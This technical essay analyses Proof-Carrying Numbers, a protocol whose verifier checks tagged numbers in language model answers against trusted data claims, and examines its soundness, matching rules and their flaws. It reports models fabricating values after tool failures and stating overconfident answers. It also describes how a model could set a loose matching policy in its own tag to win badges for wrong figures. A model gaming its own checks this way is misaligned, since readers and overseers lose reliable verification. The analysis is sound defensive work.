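# Soundness, completeness and fail-closed behaviour in verifiers that check language model output against claims

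## What a claim-checking verifier does and what its three properties promise

A claim-checking verifier is a program that compares the values in a language model's answer with records from a trusted source and shows the reader a check mark beside each value that agrees. Developers build such programs because language models sometimes print values that differ from the data in their input, an error that researchers call numeric hallucination. How useful these marks are depends on three properties. A verifier is *sound* if every marked value really matches its record, *complete* if it marks every matching value that the model has tagged properly, and *fail-closed* if it always leaves a value unverified when the check is missing or broken.

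*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a preprint by Solatorio (2025), gives the central statement of these properties for numbers and describes a protocol of the same name. Its running example is the World Bank's figure of 5.7% for Philippine GDP growth in 2024. A model that has retrieved this figure may still write 6 or some other number. Solatorio calls this a presentation-layer problem, meaning that the system received the right value but displayed a different one.

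### From a question to a mark

PCN has four parts, and Solatorio's appendix follows one question through them: "What is the gdp growth of the Philippines in 2024?"

The *retriever* fetches data. In the demonstration, it is a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which models call outside tools. It draws on the World Bank's World Development Indicators, and it returned one record containing the country, the year, the value 5.69201612823412 and the identifier 0328. Each such structured record is a *claim*, and the claims fetched for one answer make up the *claim set*.

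The *generator* is the language model. It is instructed to wrap every number it takes from a tool in a tag with the claim's identifier. Tagged numbers are called *claim-bound tokens*, and untagged ones are called *bare numbers*. Here the model wrote 5.69.

The *verifier* builds a lookup table of claims from the tool's output, so the model's text does not affect the reference values. It then finds each tag in the answer, removes any verification marks already inside it, looks up the identifier and compares the number with the stored value. The comparison follows a *policy*, the declared list of ways a displayed value may agree with a stored one. The check in the demonstration failed because its policy was exact equality and 5.69 does not equal 5.69201612823412.

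The *renderer* turns the result into what the reader sees. A verified number appears with a badge and details of its source, a flagged number (one that failed its check) appears with a warning, and a bare number appears with no mark. In the demonstration, the reader saw 5.69% with a warning, although most people would call that answer correct.

The tag and the policy therefore matter as much as the digits. For a claim whose reference value is 5.7, the possible outcomes include these:

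| The model writes | Policy | Label | The reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7, tagged with the claim | Rounding to one decimal | Verified | Badge |
| 6, tagged with the claim | Rounding to one decimal | Unverified | Warning |
| 6, tagged with the claim | Rounding to a whole number | Verified | Badge |
| 5.7, tagged with an unknown identifier | Any | Unverified | Warning |
| 5.7, no tag | Any | Unverified | No mark |

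A correct 5.7 goes unmarked when the model omits the tag, and a 6 earns a badge when the policy rounds to whole numbers.

In Solatorio's notation, the claim set for a query $q$ is $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$. Each claim $c$ records an identifier, the indicator (here GDP growth), the entity (here the Philippines), the period, the reference value $v^*$, the unit $u$ and the metadata $m$, such as the dataset version. The model's output is a sequence $y$, and $t$ is a numeric *span* in it, meaning a piece of text that receives a label. The number in $t$, converted into the claim's unit, is $\hat{v}$. The matching rule $R(t, c; \Pi)$ equals 1 if $t$ agrees with $c$ in a way the policy $\Pi$ permits (exactly, after rounding, through a scale word such as "thousand", or within a tolerance if the text has a word such as "about") and 0 otherwise. The verifier is a function $A(y, C; \Pi)$ that labels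 every numeric span *verified* or *unverified*. Flagged and bare numbers both count as unverified.

### The three properties

A verifier is sound if every span it marks has the property that the mark stands for. In PCN, that property is agreement with a claim.

$$\textbf{Soundness:}\quad A \text{ labels } t \text{ verified} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, c \in C \text{ with } R(t, c; \Pi) = 1$$

Completeness is the converse of soundness, but it holds only if the model has tagged the number with a claim that exists. Solatorio therefore calls the property "completeness under honest tokens".

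$$\textbf{Completeness:}\quad t \text{ refers to } c \in C \text{ and } R(t, c; \Pi) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ labels } t \text{ verified}$$

Fail-closed behaviour determines the label for every other span, whether it has no valid reference, refers to a claim outside the set, or has a value that does not match.

$$\textbf{Fail-closed:}\quad t \text{ refers to no } c \in C, \text{ or } R(t, c; \Pi) = 0 \text{ for its claim} \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ labels } t \text{ unverified}$$

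None of these properties is much use alone. A program that marks nothing is sound, because it never awards a mark that could be wrong, and it is also fail-closed, but it is not complete and gives the reader no information. A program that marks every number is complete, because every honest match gets a mark, but it is not sound, because it also marks every fabrication.

Together, completeness and fail-closed behaviour allow only one labelling, in which a span is verified exactly when it refers to a claim in the set and matches that claim. Soundness follows, since every verified span matches the claim it refers to. Soundness is still worth stating separately because readers rely on it when they look at a badge. The formal definition of fail-closed behaviour leaves out runtime failures. A lookup can time out or a parser can crash, and then $R$ has no value. The label must be unverified in those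 cases too.

The trade-off between accepting bad claims and rejecting good ones is harder to avoid for verifiers that have to judge meaning. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested automatic checkers on 208 pairs of a scientific statement and a passage, with human labels for whether the passage supports the statement. One checker accepted 90% of the supported statements but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. Another rejected 97% of the unsupported statements but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a related result for programs that learn from feedback how to verify reasoning, starting from a finite class $H$ of candidate verifiers. A learner that may err in both directions makes at most on the order of $\log |H|$ mistakes. For some classes, a learner that must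 never accept bad reasoning makes at least $|H| - 1$ mistakes, all of them rejections of good reasoning. PCN avoids this problem because its designers write the matching rule in advance, so it doesn't have to be learned.

The tradeoff is that their promise is narrow, because agreeing with a claim is a much weaker property than being the right number for the sentence. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked models about Indian mutual funds and supplied data with ambiguous field names. When asked for the net inflow into equity funds and given a record with a field called "growth", GPT-4.1 answered Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is ten million). That figure was the month's change in assets, and the true inflow was Rs. 29,329 crore. If the claim set contained that record and the text were properly tagged, a PCN verifier would find an exact match and award the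 badge, and it would be sound in doing so.

Even if the proof is correct, the formal property may not support everything readers take the mark to mean. The documentation of the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, which uses PCN, defines a verified badge to mean that the number came from a tool result the reader can trace. That definition is fairly close to the theorem, but the heading above it, "See which numbers you can trust", goes well beyond the theorem.

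### Where the terms come from

In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it proves all the true ones. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) applies these terms to models that interpret medical images, but measures both properties as percentages. Soundness is the share of a model's stated diagnoses that follow from its own findings, and completeness is the share of the diagnoses entailed by those findings that the model states. Some of the models it evaluates score high on soundness and low on completeness, meaning they rarely state an unsupported diagnosis but often omit one that their findings entail. PCN uses both terms in the stricter logical sense, so a single counterexample refutes either property.

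The word "honest" suggests a different origin, the theory of interactive proofs, where a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. Such a system is complete if an honest prover with a true statement succeeds, and sound if a dishonest prover with a false statement has only a small probability of succeeding. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies these definitions to a setting in which strangers run a language model for payment. A run that follows the protocol passes the checks except with a small probability, such as one in a thousand, and a run that deviates from it to save work has only a negligible probability of escaping detection. In PCN the language model is the prover, and a token is honest if it refers to a real claim and matches it, whatever the model's intent. PCN's core theorems contain no probabilities, because the verifier is deterministic and always returns the same label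 for the same input.

Determinism matters here. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as both prover and verifier, and points out that soundness and completeness then do not hold automatically. The verifier may reject a good argument, which breaks completeness, or miss a flaw, which breaks soundness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers nearly disappeared, and the verdicts were close to chance.

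The term "fail-closed" comes from security engineering. A firewall fails closed if it blocks all traffic when its filter crashes, and fails open if it lets everything through. The designer chooses which error to accept when something breaks. A fail-closed verifier would leave a true number unmarked rather than risk marking a false one.

### Why retrieval, citations and confidence scores do not suffice

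Retrieval puts the right data in front of the model but doesn't constrain what the model writes. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what happens when retrieval returns nothing usable. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash, by now an old model, to call tools for values such as an account balance, and always sent back a broken result. In 14.10% of responses the model asserted a value that the result could not support or declined for an invented reason. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success with the value redacted. Adding an instruction to declare whether retrieval had worked cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The declarations were faithful 99.7% to 99.9% of the time, so a simple program can read them and detect most failures. This method still relies on the model to report correctly whether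 retrieval worked. A fail-closed verifier leaves an invented balance unverified whatever the model does, because no claim contains the number.

Newer models copy and calculate more reliably. In one of the studies by Yadav and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered every fully specified question about fund returns correctly. This weakens any argument for verifiers that depends on models often getting numbers wrong. In the World Bank blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio instead argues that high average accuracy is of little use to a journalist or an official who needs to know whether the one number on the screen is faithful to the data.

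A citation identifies a source but does not establish that the source contains the number. Automatic checkers can test each citation, but the result depends heavily on the checker. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on identical answers and measured rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to about 18%, with most of the increase coming from strict checkers rejecting good citations. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), frontier models wrongly accepted between 40% and 63% of legal citations in which the cited authority discussed the right topic but made a different point. Goo and colleagues offer a threshold guaranteed to catch an unsupported citation with at least a chosen probability, provided that new citations resemble those used for calibration. This guarantee limits the rate of misses but does not establish whether any given citation is supported, whereas soundness covers each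 marked number individually.

Confidence scores are often wrong. In a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, most of all on hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open mathematical problems that it expected to resolve. Its mean stated chance of success was 0.617, but its actual success rate was 0.103. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) counted 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence from six laboratories' models. For 120 of them (72%), that confidence was about 80 or more out of 100, though the share falls to about half under an alternative, provisional scoring.

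Calibration varies between models, though. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) compared 15 models by Brier score, a measure of error in stated probabilities for which lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, well ahead of a baseline of 0.1875, while one small model scored 0.367. Calibration may keep improving, but even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and those wrong answers would have the same confidence score as the correct ones.

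### The standing of the PCN paper

Solatorio works in the World Bank's Development Data Group, and the preprint's disclaimer attributes its conclusions to the author, not the Bank. Each theorem has a proof sketch of a sentence or two. That may well be enough for a program this simple, but the sketches concern an idealised function $A$, not any particular code.

The World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository offers open-source packages in TypeScript and Python, and lists "Formally verified" among the protocol's features. In software engineering, that phrase normally means that a machine has checked a proof about the program, but the paper contains no machine-checked proof. The World Bank's project site uses the more accurate phrase "Formally grounded".

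The paper also contains no quantitative evaluation. Solatorio writes that early experiments suggest models can learn to emit claim tags with "reasonable recall", but gives no figure. This recall limits how many correct numbers a PCN system can mark, because a number without a tag never gets a badge.

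## Writing the rule for when a value matches a claim

The matching rule determines whether a tagged number gets a badge. PCN's soundness theorem takes this rule as given, so the theorem still holds if the rule accepts a wrong number and that number gets a badge. Solatorio defines four rules, and a number matches its claim if any rule in the policy holds.

As before, $v^*$ is the reference value and $\hat{v}$ the displayed number in the claim's unit.

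### The four rules

The strictest rule is exact equality:

$$R_{\text{exact}}(t, c) = 1 \iff \hat{v} = v^*$$

The 5.69 in Solatorio's demonstration failed under exact equality because the model would have had to print all fourteen decimal places of 5.69201612823412 to get a badge. The rule works better for values with few digits, such as a tablet strength or the number of seats in a parliament.

The rounding rule compares the two numbers after rounding both to $d$ decimals:

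$$R_{\text{round}}^{(d)}(t, c) = 1 \iff \text{round}_d(v^*) = \text{round}_d(\hat{v})$$

With $d = 2$, the reference value rounds to 5.69, which matches the displayed value, so the answer in the demonstration would have passed. With $d = 1$ both round to 5.7, and with $d = 0$ both round to 6.

The alias rule is for numbers written with a scale word. The policy lists the permitted factors in a set $S$, for example 1,000 for "K" or "thousand":

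$$R_{\text{alias}}(t, c) = 1 \iff v^* = s \cdot \hat{v} \text{ for some } s \in S$$

If the claim is 5,700 and the model writes "5.7 thousand", the rule holds because 5.7 × 1,000 = 5,700.

The tolerance rule permits approximate figures if the text admits that they are approximate. It has an absolute margin $\delta$, a relative margin $\rho$ and a set $Q$ of qualifiers such as "about" and "approximately":

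$$R_{\text{tol}}^{(\delta, \rho)}(t, c) = 1 \iff |\hat{v} - v^*| \le \max(\delta, \rho |v^*|) \text{ and } t \text{ includes a word from } Q$$

For a claim of 5.7 with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the relative margin is 0.114. This margin applies because it is larger than 0.1, so any number from 5.586 to 5.814 is close enough. "About 5.8" therefore gets a badge, but a plain "5.8" does not because the qualifier is missing, and "about 6" does not because it is outside the range.

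### Wrong numbers that pass

The counterexamples that follow aren't in Solatorio's paper. They come from putting numbers into its formulas.

Suppose the claim is 5.7, the policy rounds to whole numbers, and the model writes 6.4. Both numbers round to 6, so they match and the reader sees 6.4 with a badge. A claim of 5.7 would match anything from 5.5 up to just under 6.5. The same problem occurs at every precision. With one decimal, a displayed 5.74 matches a claim of 5.692, although the model invented the second decimal. In general, the displayed number can differ from the claim by almost a full unit in the last permitted digit, while correct rounding never changes a number by more than half a unit.

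The repair is to round only the claim:

$$\hat{v} = \text{round}_d(v^*)$$

Now 6 passes for a claim of 5.7 and 6.4 fails. Official European medicines laboratories already round only one of the two numbers they compare. Under EDQM's *Annex 1 to OMCL GL Evaluation and Reporting of Results Rounding*, analysts round the measured value and compare it with the limit exactly as the specification states it. Solatorio's worked examples also fit the repaired rule. In them, a displayed 6 gets the badge because 5.7 rounds to 6, and the displayed number is never rounded, so Solatorio may have intended the repaired version.

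The alias rule has a different kind of gap. It requires some factor in $S$ to turn the displayed number into the claim, but it doesn't require the corresponding word to appear in the text. If the claim is 5,700 and the model writes "5.7" with no "thousand", the factor 1,000 still makes the equation true, so the verifier gives a badge to a figure that is too small by a factor of 1,000. Scale errors are common enough that a statistics-checking tool listed on Glama, a directory of tools for language models, has diagnostics for millions given as billions and for percentages given as decimals. The alias rule would certify both errors if the factors were in its set. The verifier should read the scale word from the text and use only that factor. If $s(t)$ is the factor, with $s(t) = 1$ when there is no scale word, the rule becomes $\hat{v} \cdot s(t) = v^*$.

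Even then the alias rule is too strict for ordinary writing, because it requires exact equality after scaling. The sample prompt in Solatorio's appendix gives the GDP of the Philippines in 2020 as 361,751,145,451.597 US dollars. Most people would write this as 361.8 billion, but that is 361,800,000,000, which doesn't equal the claim. The rounded figure also fails the rounding rule at any number of decimal places. A policy can permit both scaling and rounding, but each rule applies separately, so no rule permits scaling followed by rounding.

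The tolerance rule can accept badly wrong values when the claim is close to zero. Suppose the claim is growth of 0.05% and the absolute margin $\delta$ is 0.1. The permitted interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so "about −0.04" passes, and the reader sees a badge on a figure that means the economy shrank when it grew. Requiring the displayed number to be zero or have the same sign as the claim removes this case, but "about 0.15", three times the true figure, would still pass. The absolute margin therefore has to be small compared with the smallest values in the data. It can't be dropped, because the relative margin is zero when the claim is zero.

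The qualifier set $Q$ also needs some care because "nearly" and "over" are not symmetric, unlike "about" and "roughly". If a developer adds "nearly" to $Q$, the verifier gives a badge to "nearly 5.8" for a claim of 5.7, but it also gives one to "nearly 5.6", which is false because 5.7 is greater than 5.6.

### What PCN's published packages settle

Solatorio's repository contains a policy schema and a set of shared tests, the common reference for the TypeScript and Python versions. The packages' documentation does not show that the code avoids these errors. Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/core*, a copy of the TypeScript core's documentation, names the comparison function, `compareByPolicy`, but gives no formula for it. Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/ui*, which covers the components that draw the badges, has an example with a displayed number of 42 and a policy of rounding to zero decimals. The result is the same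 whether or not the function rounds the displayed number.

A developer can check whether the code follows the formula as printed by registering a claim of 5.7, setting the policy to rounding with zero decimals, and displaying 6.4. If a badge appears, the code follows the formula.

The qualifier is harder to account for. According to Pkg Stats, the component that reads the model's tags takes an identifier, a policy name, a number of decimals and a tolerance, but no qualifiers or scale words. Unless the code looks for "about" on its own, a plain "5.8" can get a badge for a claim of 5.7 under a tolerance policy. This is more likely because Solatorio's prompt instructs the model to wrap the number, so the "about" in "about 3%" will usually be outside the tag, and the sample verifier in the paper's appendix extracts only the text inside it.

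### When a looser policy keeps earlier badges

Developers may want to offer several policies, and Solatorio suggests presets named strict, rounded and approximate. The monotonicity lemma is meant to make switching between them predictable. If $\Pi_1$ is stricter than $\Pi_2$, written $\Pi_1 \preceq \Pi_2$, then

$$\{t : t \text{ is verified under } \Pi_1\} \subseteq \{t : t \text{ is verified under } \Pi_2\}$$

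In other words, loosening the policy never removes a badge, and tightening it never adds one.

Whether the lemma is true depends on what "stricter" means, which the paper doesn't define. If it means that every match under $\Pi_1$ is also a match under $\Pi_2$, the lemma is true by definition, and a developer learns nothing new from it because they would have to establish the inclusion first. If it means that $\Pi_2$ permits all the rules in $\Pi_1$ with the same settings, and possibly more, the lemma is true because a number that satisfies a rule in $\Pi_1$ also satisfies that rule in $\Pi_2$.

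Most people, however, would call a policy with two decimals stricter than a policy with one, and under that meaning the lemma is false. Suppose the claim is 5.451 and the displayed number is 5.449. At one decimal, 5.451 becomes 5.5 and 5.449 becomes 5.4, so the number gets a warning. At two decimals, both become 5.45 and the number gets a badge. Tightening the policy from one decimal to two therefore turns a warning into a badge, which Solatorio's lemma is supposed to rule out.

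The number of decimals is the only setting with this defect. A larger $\delta$ or $\rho$ widens the permitted interval around the same centre, and a longer list of scale words or qualifiers only adds matches. Presets can also break the lemma if each one replaces the previous one. A plain "5.7" passes under rounding but fails under a policy that contains only the tolerance rule, because the number has no "about" before it. Each preset should therefore contain all the rules of the stricter ones.

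Rounding only the claim, which fixed the 6.4 example, makes the failure of monotonicity much more common. For the claim 5.692, a displayed 5.69 passes at two decimals. At one decimal the rule demands 5.7, so 5.69 fails even though it is closer to the truth. The policy ought to set a minimum number of decimals and let the text determine how many there actually are. Let $x$ be the number as printed, $k$ the number of decimals printed, and $s(t)$ the factor for the scale word as before. Then a single rule can replace exact, rounded and alias matching for most purposes:

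$$x = \text{round}_k\!\left(\frac{v^*}{s(t)}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad k \ge d$$

A displayed 6.4 fails against a claim of 5.7 because it has one decimal and would have to equal 5.7. A bare "5.7" fails against a claim of 5,700 because there is no scale word to divide by. "361.8 billion" passes because 361.751 rounds to 361.8. The number 5.449 fails against 5.451 at every setting. Lowering $d$ now only adds permitted numbers, so the monotonicity lemma also holds for decimals.

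The rule can still accept a poor approximation when the scale word is large. "0.4 trillion" has one decimal place and is a correct rounding of 361.751 billion, but it is more than 10% too high. Requiring a minimum number of significant digits is safer for scaled numbers. With a minimum of two, the model would have to write "0.36 trillion" or a more precise figure.

### Turning text into a number

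All of these formulas assume that the verifier has already converted text into a number in the right unit. Several errors can happen in that conversion.

Unit conversion can make a correct value fail a test of exact equality. SNOMED International's *Concrete Domain Decimal Places and Rounding*, a discussion of how to record drug strengths in a clinical terminology, describes a product that releases 5 mg per 24 hours. The hourly rate is 208.333… micrograms, which the terminology's convention cuts to three decimals. Multiplying 208.333 by 24 gives 4,999.992 micrograms instead of 5,000. The participants considered the difference too small to matter, but a verifier with an exact policy would put a warning on the correct dose. The verifier can avoid this by converting the claim into the unit of the displayed number and then rounding, because 4.999992 mg rounds to 5 mg.

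A verifier can convert units only if it has a record of them. Solatorio's formal definition of a claim includes the unit, but the claims in the appendix code have only a country, a date, a value and an indicator code. Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/data360* documents the ready-made version for Data360, the World Bank's data platform, and lists four fields that this version reads: the identifier, observed value, area and period. A developer who wants to check "5.7 thousand" or "5 mg" will probably have to add separate fields for the unit and the scale.

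Floating-point arithmetic creates smaller discrepancies. Most software stores numbers in binary with about 16 significant digits, and most decimal fractions have no exact binary form. Suppose the source stores a rate as 0.07 and the model writes 7%. An exact equality check fails if the program multiplies the stored rate by 100, because the result is 7.000000000000001, but succeeds if it multiplies the model's 7 by 0.01. Rounding can also give the wrong result. The stored form of 1.005 is slightly below 1.005, so it rounds to 1.00 at two decimals instead of 1.01. Occasionally, two different numbers pass as equal because they have the same stored form, as 9,007,199,254,740,992 and 9,007,199,254,740,993 do. Decimal arithmetic on the digits exactly as the source published them solves all of these problems, and it takes negligible computation for the few numbers in an answer.

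Exact ties need their own rule. ServiceNow's *Rounding and precision in indicators* describes two conventions in a single business software product. At zero decimals, the product rounds a tie to the nearest even number, so 9.5 becomes 10 and 4.5 becomes 4. At one decimal, 4.45 becomes 4.5, whereas rounding to even would give 4.4. Python's built-in rounding function turns 2.5 into 2, while JavaScript's turns it into 3. Since PCN has packages in both languages, a policy that says only "round to whole numbers" could produce a badge in one and a warning in the other.

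Some institutions truncate values instead of rounding them. FundApps' *Understanding how rounding and truncation apply to percentage thresholds* explains how the company's compliance software fills in reports on short positions. For Japan, the software truncates the percentage to two decimals, and for Ireland it rounds to two decimals because the regulator's form requires it. A position of 0.567% would correctly appear as 0.56% in the Japanese report and 0.57% in the Irish one.

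The numbers 3, 3.0 and 3.00 are equal, but writing 3.00 implies that the figure is accurate to the second decimal. If the claim is 3.04 and the policy is rounding to one decimal, "3.00%" gets a badge under the printed formula, because both sides become 3.0. The combined rule rejects it, since the claim is 3.04 at two decimals. To apply that rule, the verifier must count the decimals in the text before converting it to a number, because the conversion discards trailing zeros. The World Bank's project site names "about 3%" and "3.0%" as expressions that policies can treat explicitly, which suggests that its developers had this distinction in mind.

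Number formats depend on the language. The GDP figure in Solatorio's sample prompt contains commas, and JavaScript's standard `parseFloat` function stops at the first one and returns 361, so a correct figure would get a warning. Removing the commas first works in English, but in German or French "5,7" means 5.7, and removing the comma would make it match a claim of 57. The policy should name the number format of the answer, and the verifier should withhold the badge if the text has two possible readings.

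The model may express the sign in words rather than in the number. If the claim is −5.7 and the model writes "GDP fell by 5.7%", the tagged number is positive and doesn't match. It is better to have the model report the figure as a growth rate of −5.7% than to ignore signs, because a rule that ignores signs would also give "GDP grew by 5.7%" a badge.

### Policies for doses, statistics and journalism

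Solatorio recommends exact equality for drug doses, rounding to one decimal for economic growth, and approximate expressions within a bounded tolerance for journalism. The rules differ because the relative harm of the two possible errors depends on the kind of data. Stricter rules put warnings on more correct figures, which makes readers spend a moment checking or lose some confidence in the system, but a badge on a wrong figure can do much more harm.

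For a dose, accepting a wrong value is worse than rejecting a correct one. Solatorio cites work by Wu and colleagues in which a language model was given a deliberately altered dose and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Exact equality catches every such substitution, even when the new value is medically better than the recorded one. But this works only if the claim stores the strength as the label states it, which in the SNOMED example is 5 mg per 24 hours and not an hourly rate. The verifier should also require the unit to appear in the text, because 5 mg and 5 micrograms have the same digits.

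Official statistics already have published rounding conventions, and the obvious policy is to follow them. If a statistical agency publishes growth to one decimal, 5.7 should pass for 5.692 and 6 should not. The agency should decide whether 5.69 passes. The extra digit matches the database, but if the agency thinks its methods aren't accurate enough to justify it, the policy needs a maximum number of decimals as well as a minimum. The right number of decimals also varies between indicators. One decimal is fine for growth of 5.692%, but it rounds a rate of 0.06% to 0.1%.

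A percentage tolerance suits journalism rather badly because journalists like round numbers. With a 2% margin, a claim of 5.692 matches "about 5.8", which hardly anyone would write, but not "about 6", which many people would. A policy could instead use the combined rule with at least one decimal for plain numbers and allow whole numbers only after "about". The table compares the results, with "about" accepted only in the journalism row.

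| Use | Policy | Claim | Badge | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Exact, with the unit on the label | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5.1 mg, 5 micrograms |
| Official growth rate | At least one decimal | 5.692% | 5.7%, 5.69% | 6%, 5.8% |
| Journalism | At least one decimal, or a whole number after "about" | 5.692% | 5.7%, about 6% | 6%, about 5.8% |

This policy also avoids the error near zero. For a claim of 0.05%, "about 0%" passes and "about −0.04%" fails.

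### Who should set the policy

PCN's documents differ on who sets the matching policy. In Solatorio's paper, applications may define their own policies, and data providers can publish standard ones alongside their claims so that applications don't choose arbitrarily. In the World Bank blog post, the data that reaches the model must include a policy. The project site, which addresses developers, advertises "policies you control".

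The software also lets the language model set the matching policy. Solatorio's format for tagged numbers has an optional field for the policy, and Pkg Stats gives an example in which the model writes 3439.1 in a tag that specifies rounding to two decimals. This is convenient because the policy can be set to suit the precision of the written number. But it also lets the model loosen the rule used to check its own output. A model that writes 6 for a claim of 5.7 can specify zero decimals and get a badge. The tag component also accepts a tolerance, and its documentation describes no upper limit, so a model that writes 9 for the same claim could in principle set a tolerance of 5.

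The data provider is in the best position to set the limit. It knows how accurate its figures are and how it publishes them, and its name appears next to the badge. The application knows its readers and may have good reason to be stricter, as when a hospital uses a database whose provider permits rounding. Both can have a say if a badge requires a match under both policies:

$$R(t, c; \Pi_{\text{provider}}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R(t, c; \Pi_{\text{application}}) = 1$$

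The application can then tighten the provider's policy but never loosen it, even for settings where the monotonicity lemma fails. The verifier can either ignore a policy in the model's tag or treat it as a third condition of the same kind. If the provider has published no policy, exact equality is the safe default.

Providers' policies will still differ. Solatorio points out that such inconsistency complicates verification across several sources, and two badges in the same sentence may well stand for different degrees of agreement. In PCN's interface, readers can hover over a badge to see the source value and the rule that the displayed number had to meet.

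## Stating and proving that nothing false is marked verified

The matching rule decides whether one number agrees with one claim. Under PCN's soundness theorem, every number with a badge in the answer agrees with at least one claim in the claim set. Solatorio proves this in one sentence and then concludes that no fabricated value can get a badge. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion holds only for a narrow meaning of "fabricated".

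### Why the theorem holds

The proof depends only on how the verifier assigns labels, which comes down to four steps:

1. Label every number in the answer unverified.
2. For each tagged number, look up the tag's identifier in the claim set.
3. If the lookup returns a claim $c$, apply the matching rule $R(t, c; \Pi)$.
4. If the result is 1, change the label to verified.

Suppose a number $t$ ends up marked verified. It started as unverified and only step 4 changes a label, so step 4 must have run for $t$. That happens only if $R$ equals 1 for the claim that the lookup returned, and the lookup returns only members of $C$. So some claim in $C$ matches $t$, as the theorem requires.

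Solatorio describes this as soundness "by construction", because the program can't award a badge without finding a match. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so the theorem holds even if the model makes mistakes or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data.

The proof also uses no facts about $R$, so the flaws in the printed matching formulas pass straight through it.

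To apply the theorem to real software, a developer has to check that only the code covered by the proof can award a badge. Caches are easy to overlook. If the program stores the badge on 5.7 and the figure in the source later changes to 5.6, the stored badge no longer has a matching claim.

Solatorio's conclusion about fabricated values needs more care. In ordinary usage, a value is fabricated if the model made it up instead of reading it from the data, but $R$ only compares values and does not check where they came from. A model that ignores its data and guesses 5.7 can get a badge if a claim happens to have the value 5.7. The theorem does rule out a badge on a number that agrees with no claim. This is still useful because it covers Solatorio's main example, a model that writes 6 when the only figure it retrieved is 5.7 and the policy requires one decimal.

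### Four strengths of soundness

There are at least four things that a badge could guarantee. In the table, each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Strength | What holds for every number with a badge | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set match | Some claim in the set agrees with the number | The claim set and a matching rule |
| Named match | The claim named in the number's tag agrees with it | A lookup by identifier |
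| Meaning match | That claim has the indicator, entity, period and unit that the sentence states | A correct reading of the sentence |
| Truth | That claim is true of the world | Evidence from outside the claim set |

Solatorio's theorem, as written, promises only a set match. The four steps above deliver a named match, and so does the sample code in Solatorio's appendix, which compares each number only with the claim that its tag names. The theorem could therefore be stronger at no cost:

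$$A \text{ labels } t \text{ verified} \;\Rightarrow\; t \text{ refers to some } c \in C \text{ with } R(t, c; \Pi) = 1$$

A mechanical check can prove a set match or a named match because both concern identifiers, numbers and records that the program already has.

PCN's verifier can't establish a meaning match because it reads only the text inside the tag. Suppose "GDP growth was 5.7%" and "Inflation was 5.7%" have the same tag around 5.7. The verifier gets the same identifier and number from both sentences, so it must treat them the same way. Completeness requires a badge in the GDP sentence, so the inflation sentence gets one too. No verifier that ignores the surrounding sentence can guarantee both completeness and a meaning match, whatever its matching rule.

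A similar argument applies to truth. Suppose the source recorded growth of 5.7% but the economy actually grew by 5.2%. The answer and the claim set would be the same if 5.7% were correct, so a program that sees only those must give the same label in both cases. Solatorio accepts this limit and writes that PCN makes no claim that a dataset is true. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) limit their "verified" label in the same way in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They checked 77,272 statements in model-written memos against company filings. A "verified" statement is consistent with the chosen filings but may still be false, since companies sometimes amend their filings later.

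### Matches by chance

The difference between a set match and a named match matters most for bare numbers. Models often leave out tags, and a developer who wants more badges might check each untagged number against the whole claim set. The soundness theorem as written permits this, but PCN's fail-closed theorem doesn't.

Suppose the claim set has 60 independent claims, each equally likely to be any of 100 whole percentages. The model invents a whole percentage. Each claim has a 99% chance of differing from it, so the chance that at least one claim matches is

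$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{60} = 1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 0.45$$

An invented number would get a badge about 45% of the time. The chance falls if the numbers have a decimal place, because there are then 1,000 possible values instead of 100.

| Claims in the set | Chance match, whole percentages | Chance match, one decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

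Sixty claims is not a large set. A question about one indicator in three countries over twenty years would produce that many.

In real data, figures from neighbouring years are often similar, so 60 claims may cover fewer distinct values than the 60 independent claims assumed above. But language models also tend to invent plausible numbers close to the real ones. If the claims and the invented number are each equally likely to be any whole percentage from 0 to 9, as growth rates might be, the chance of a match rises to 99.8%.

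With a named match, the number has to agree with the one claim its tag names. A random whole percentage does so 1% of the time, however many claims the set contains. If the tag names the right claim, a lucky guess does no harm, because the reader sees the correct figure.

### The right number from the wrong claim

Models usually copy numbers rather than invent them at random, so the more realistic danger is a correctly copied number in the wrong sentence. Suppose a model writes "Inflation was 5.7%" and tags the number with the claim that Philippine GDP grew 5.7% in 2024. The verifier finds that the numbers match and puts a verified badge on an inflation figure that the source never gave.

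The set match and the named match hold here, but the meaning match fails. The same happens if the sentence names Indonesia instead of the Philippines or gives the year as 2023. Someone who opens the badge's details may notice the error if the interface shows the indicator, the country and the year.

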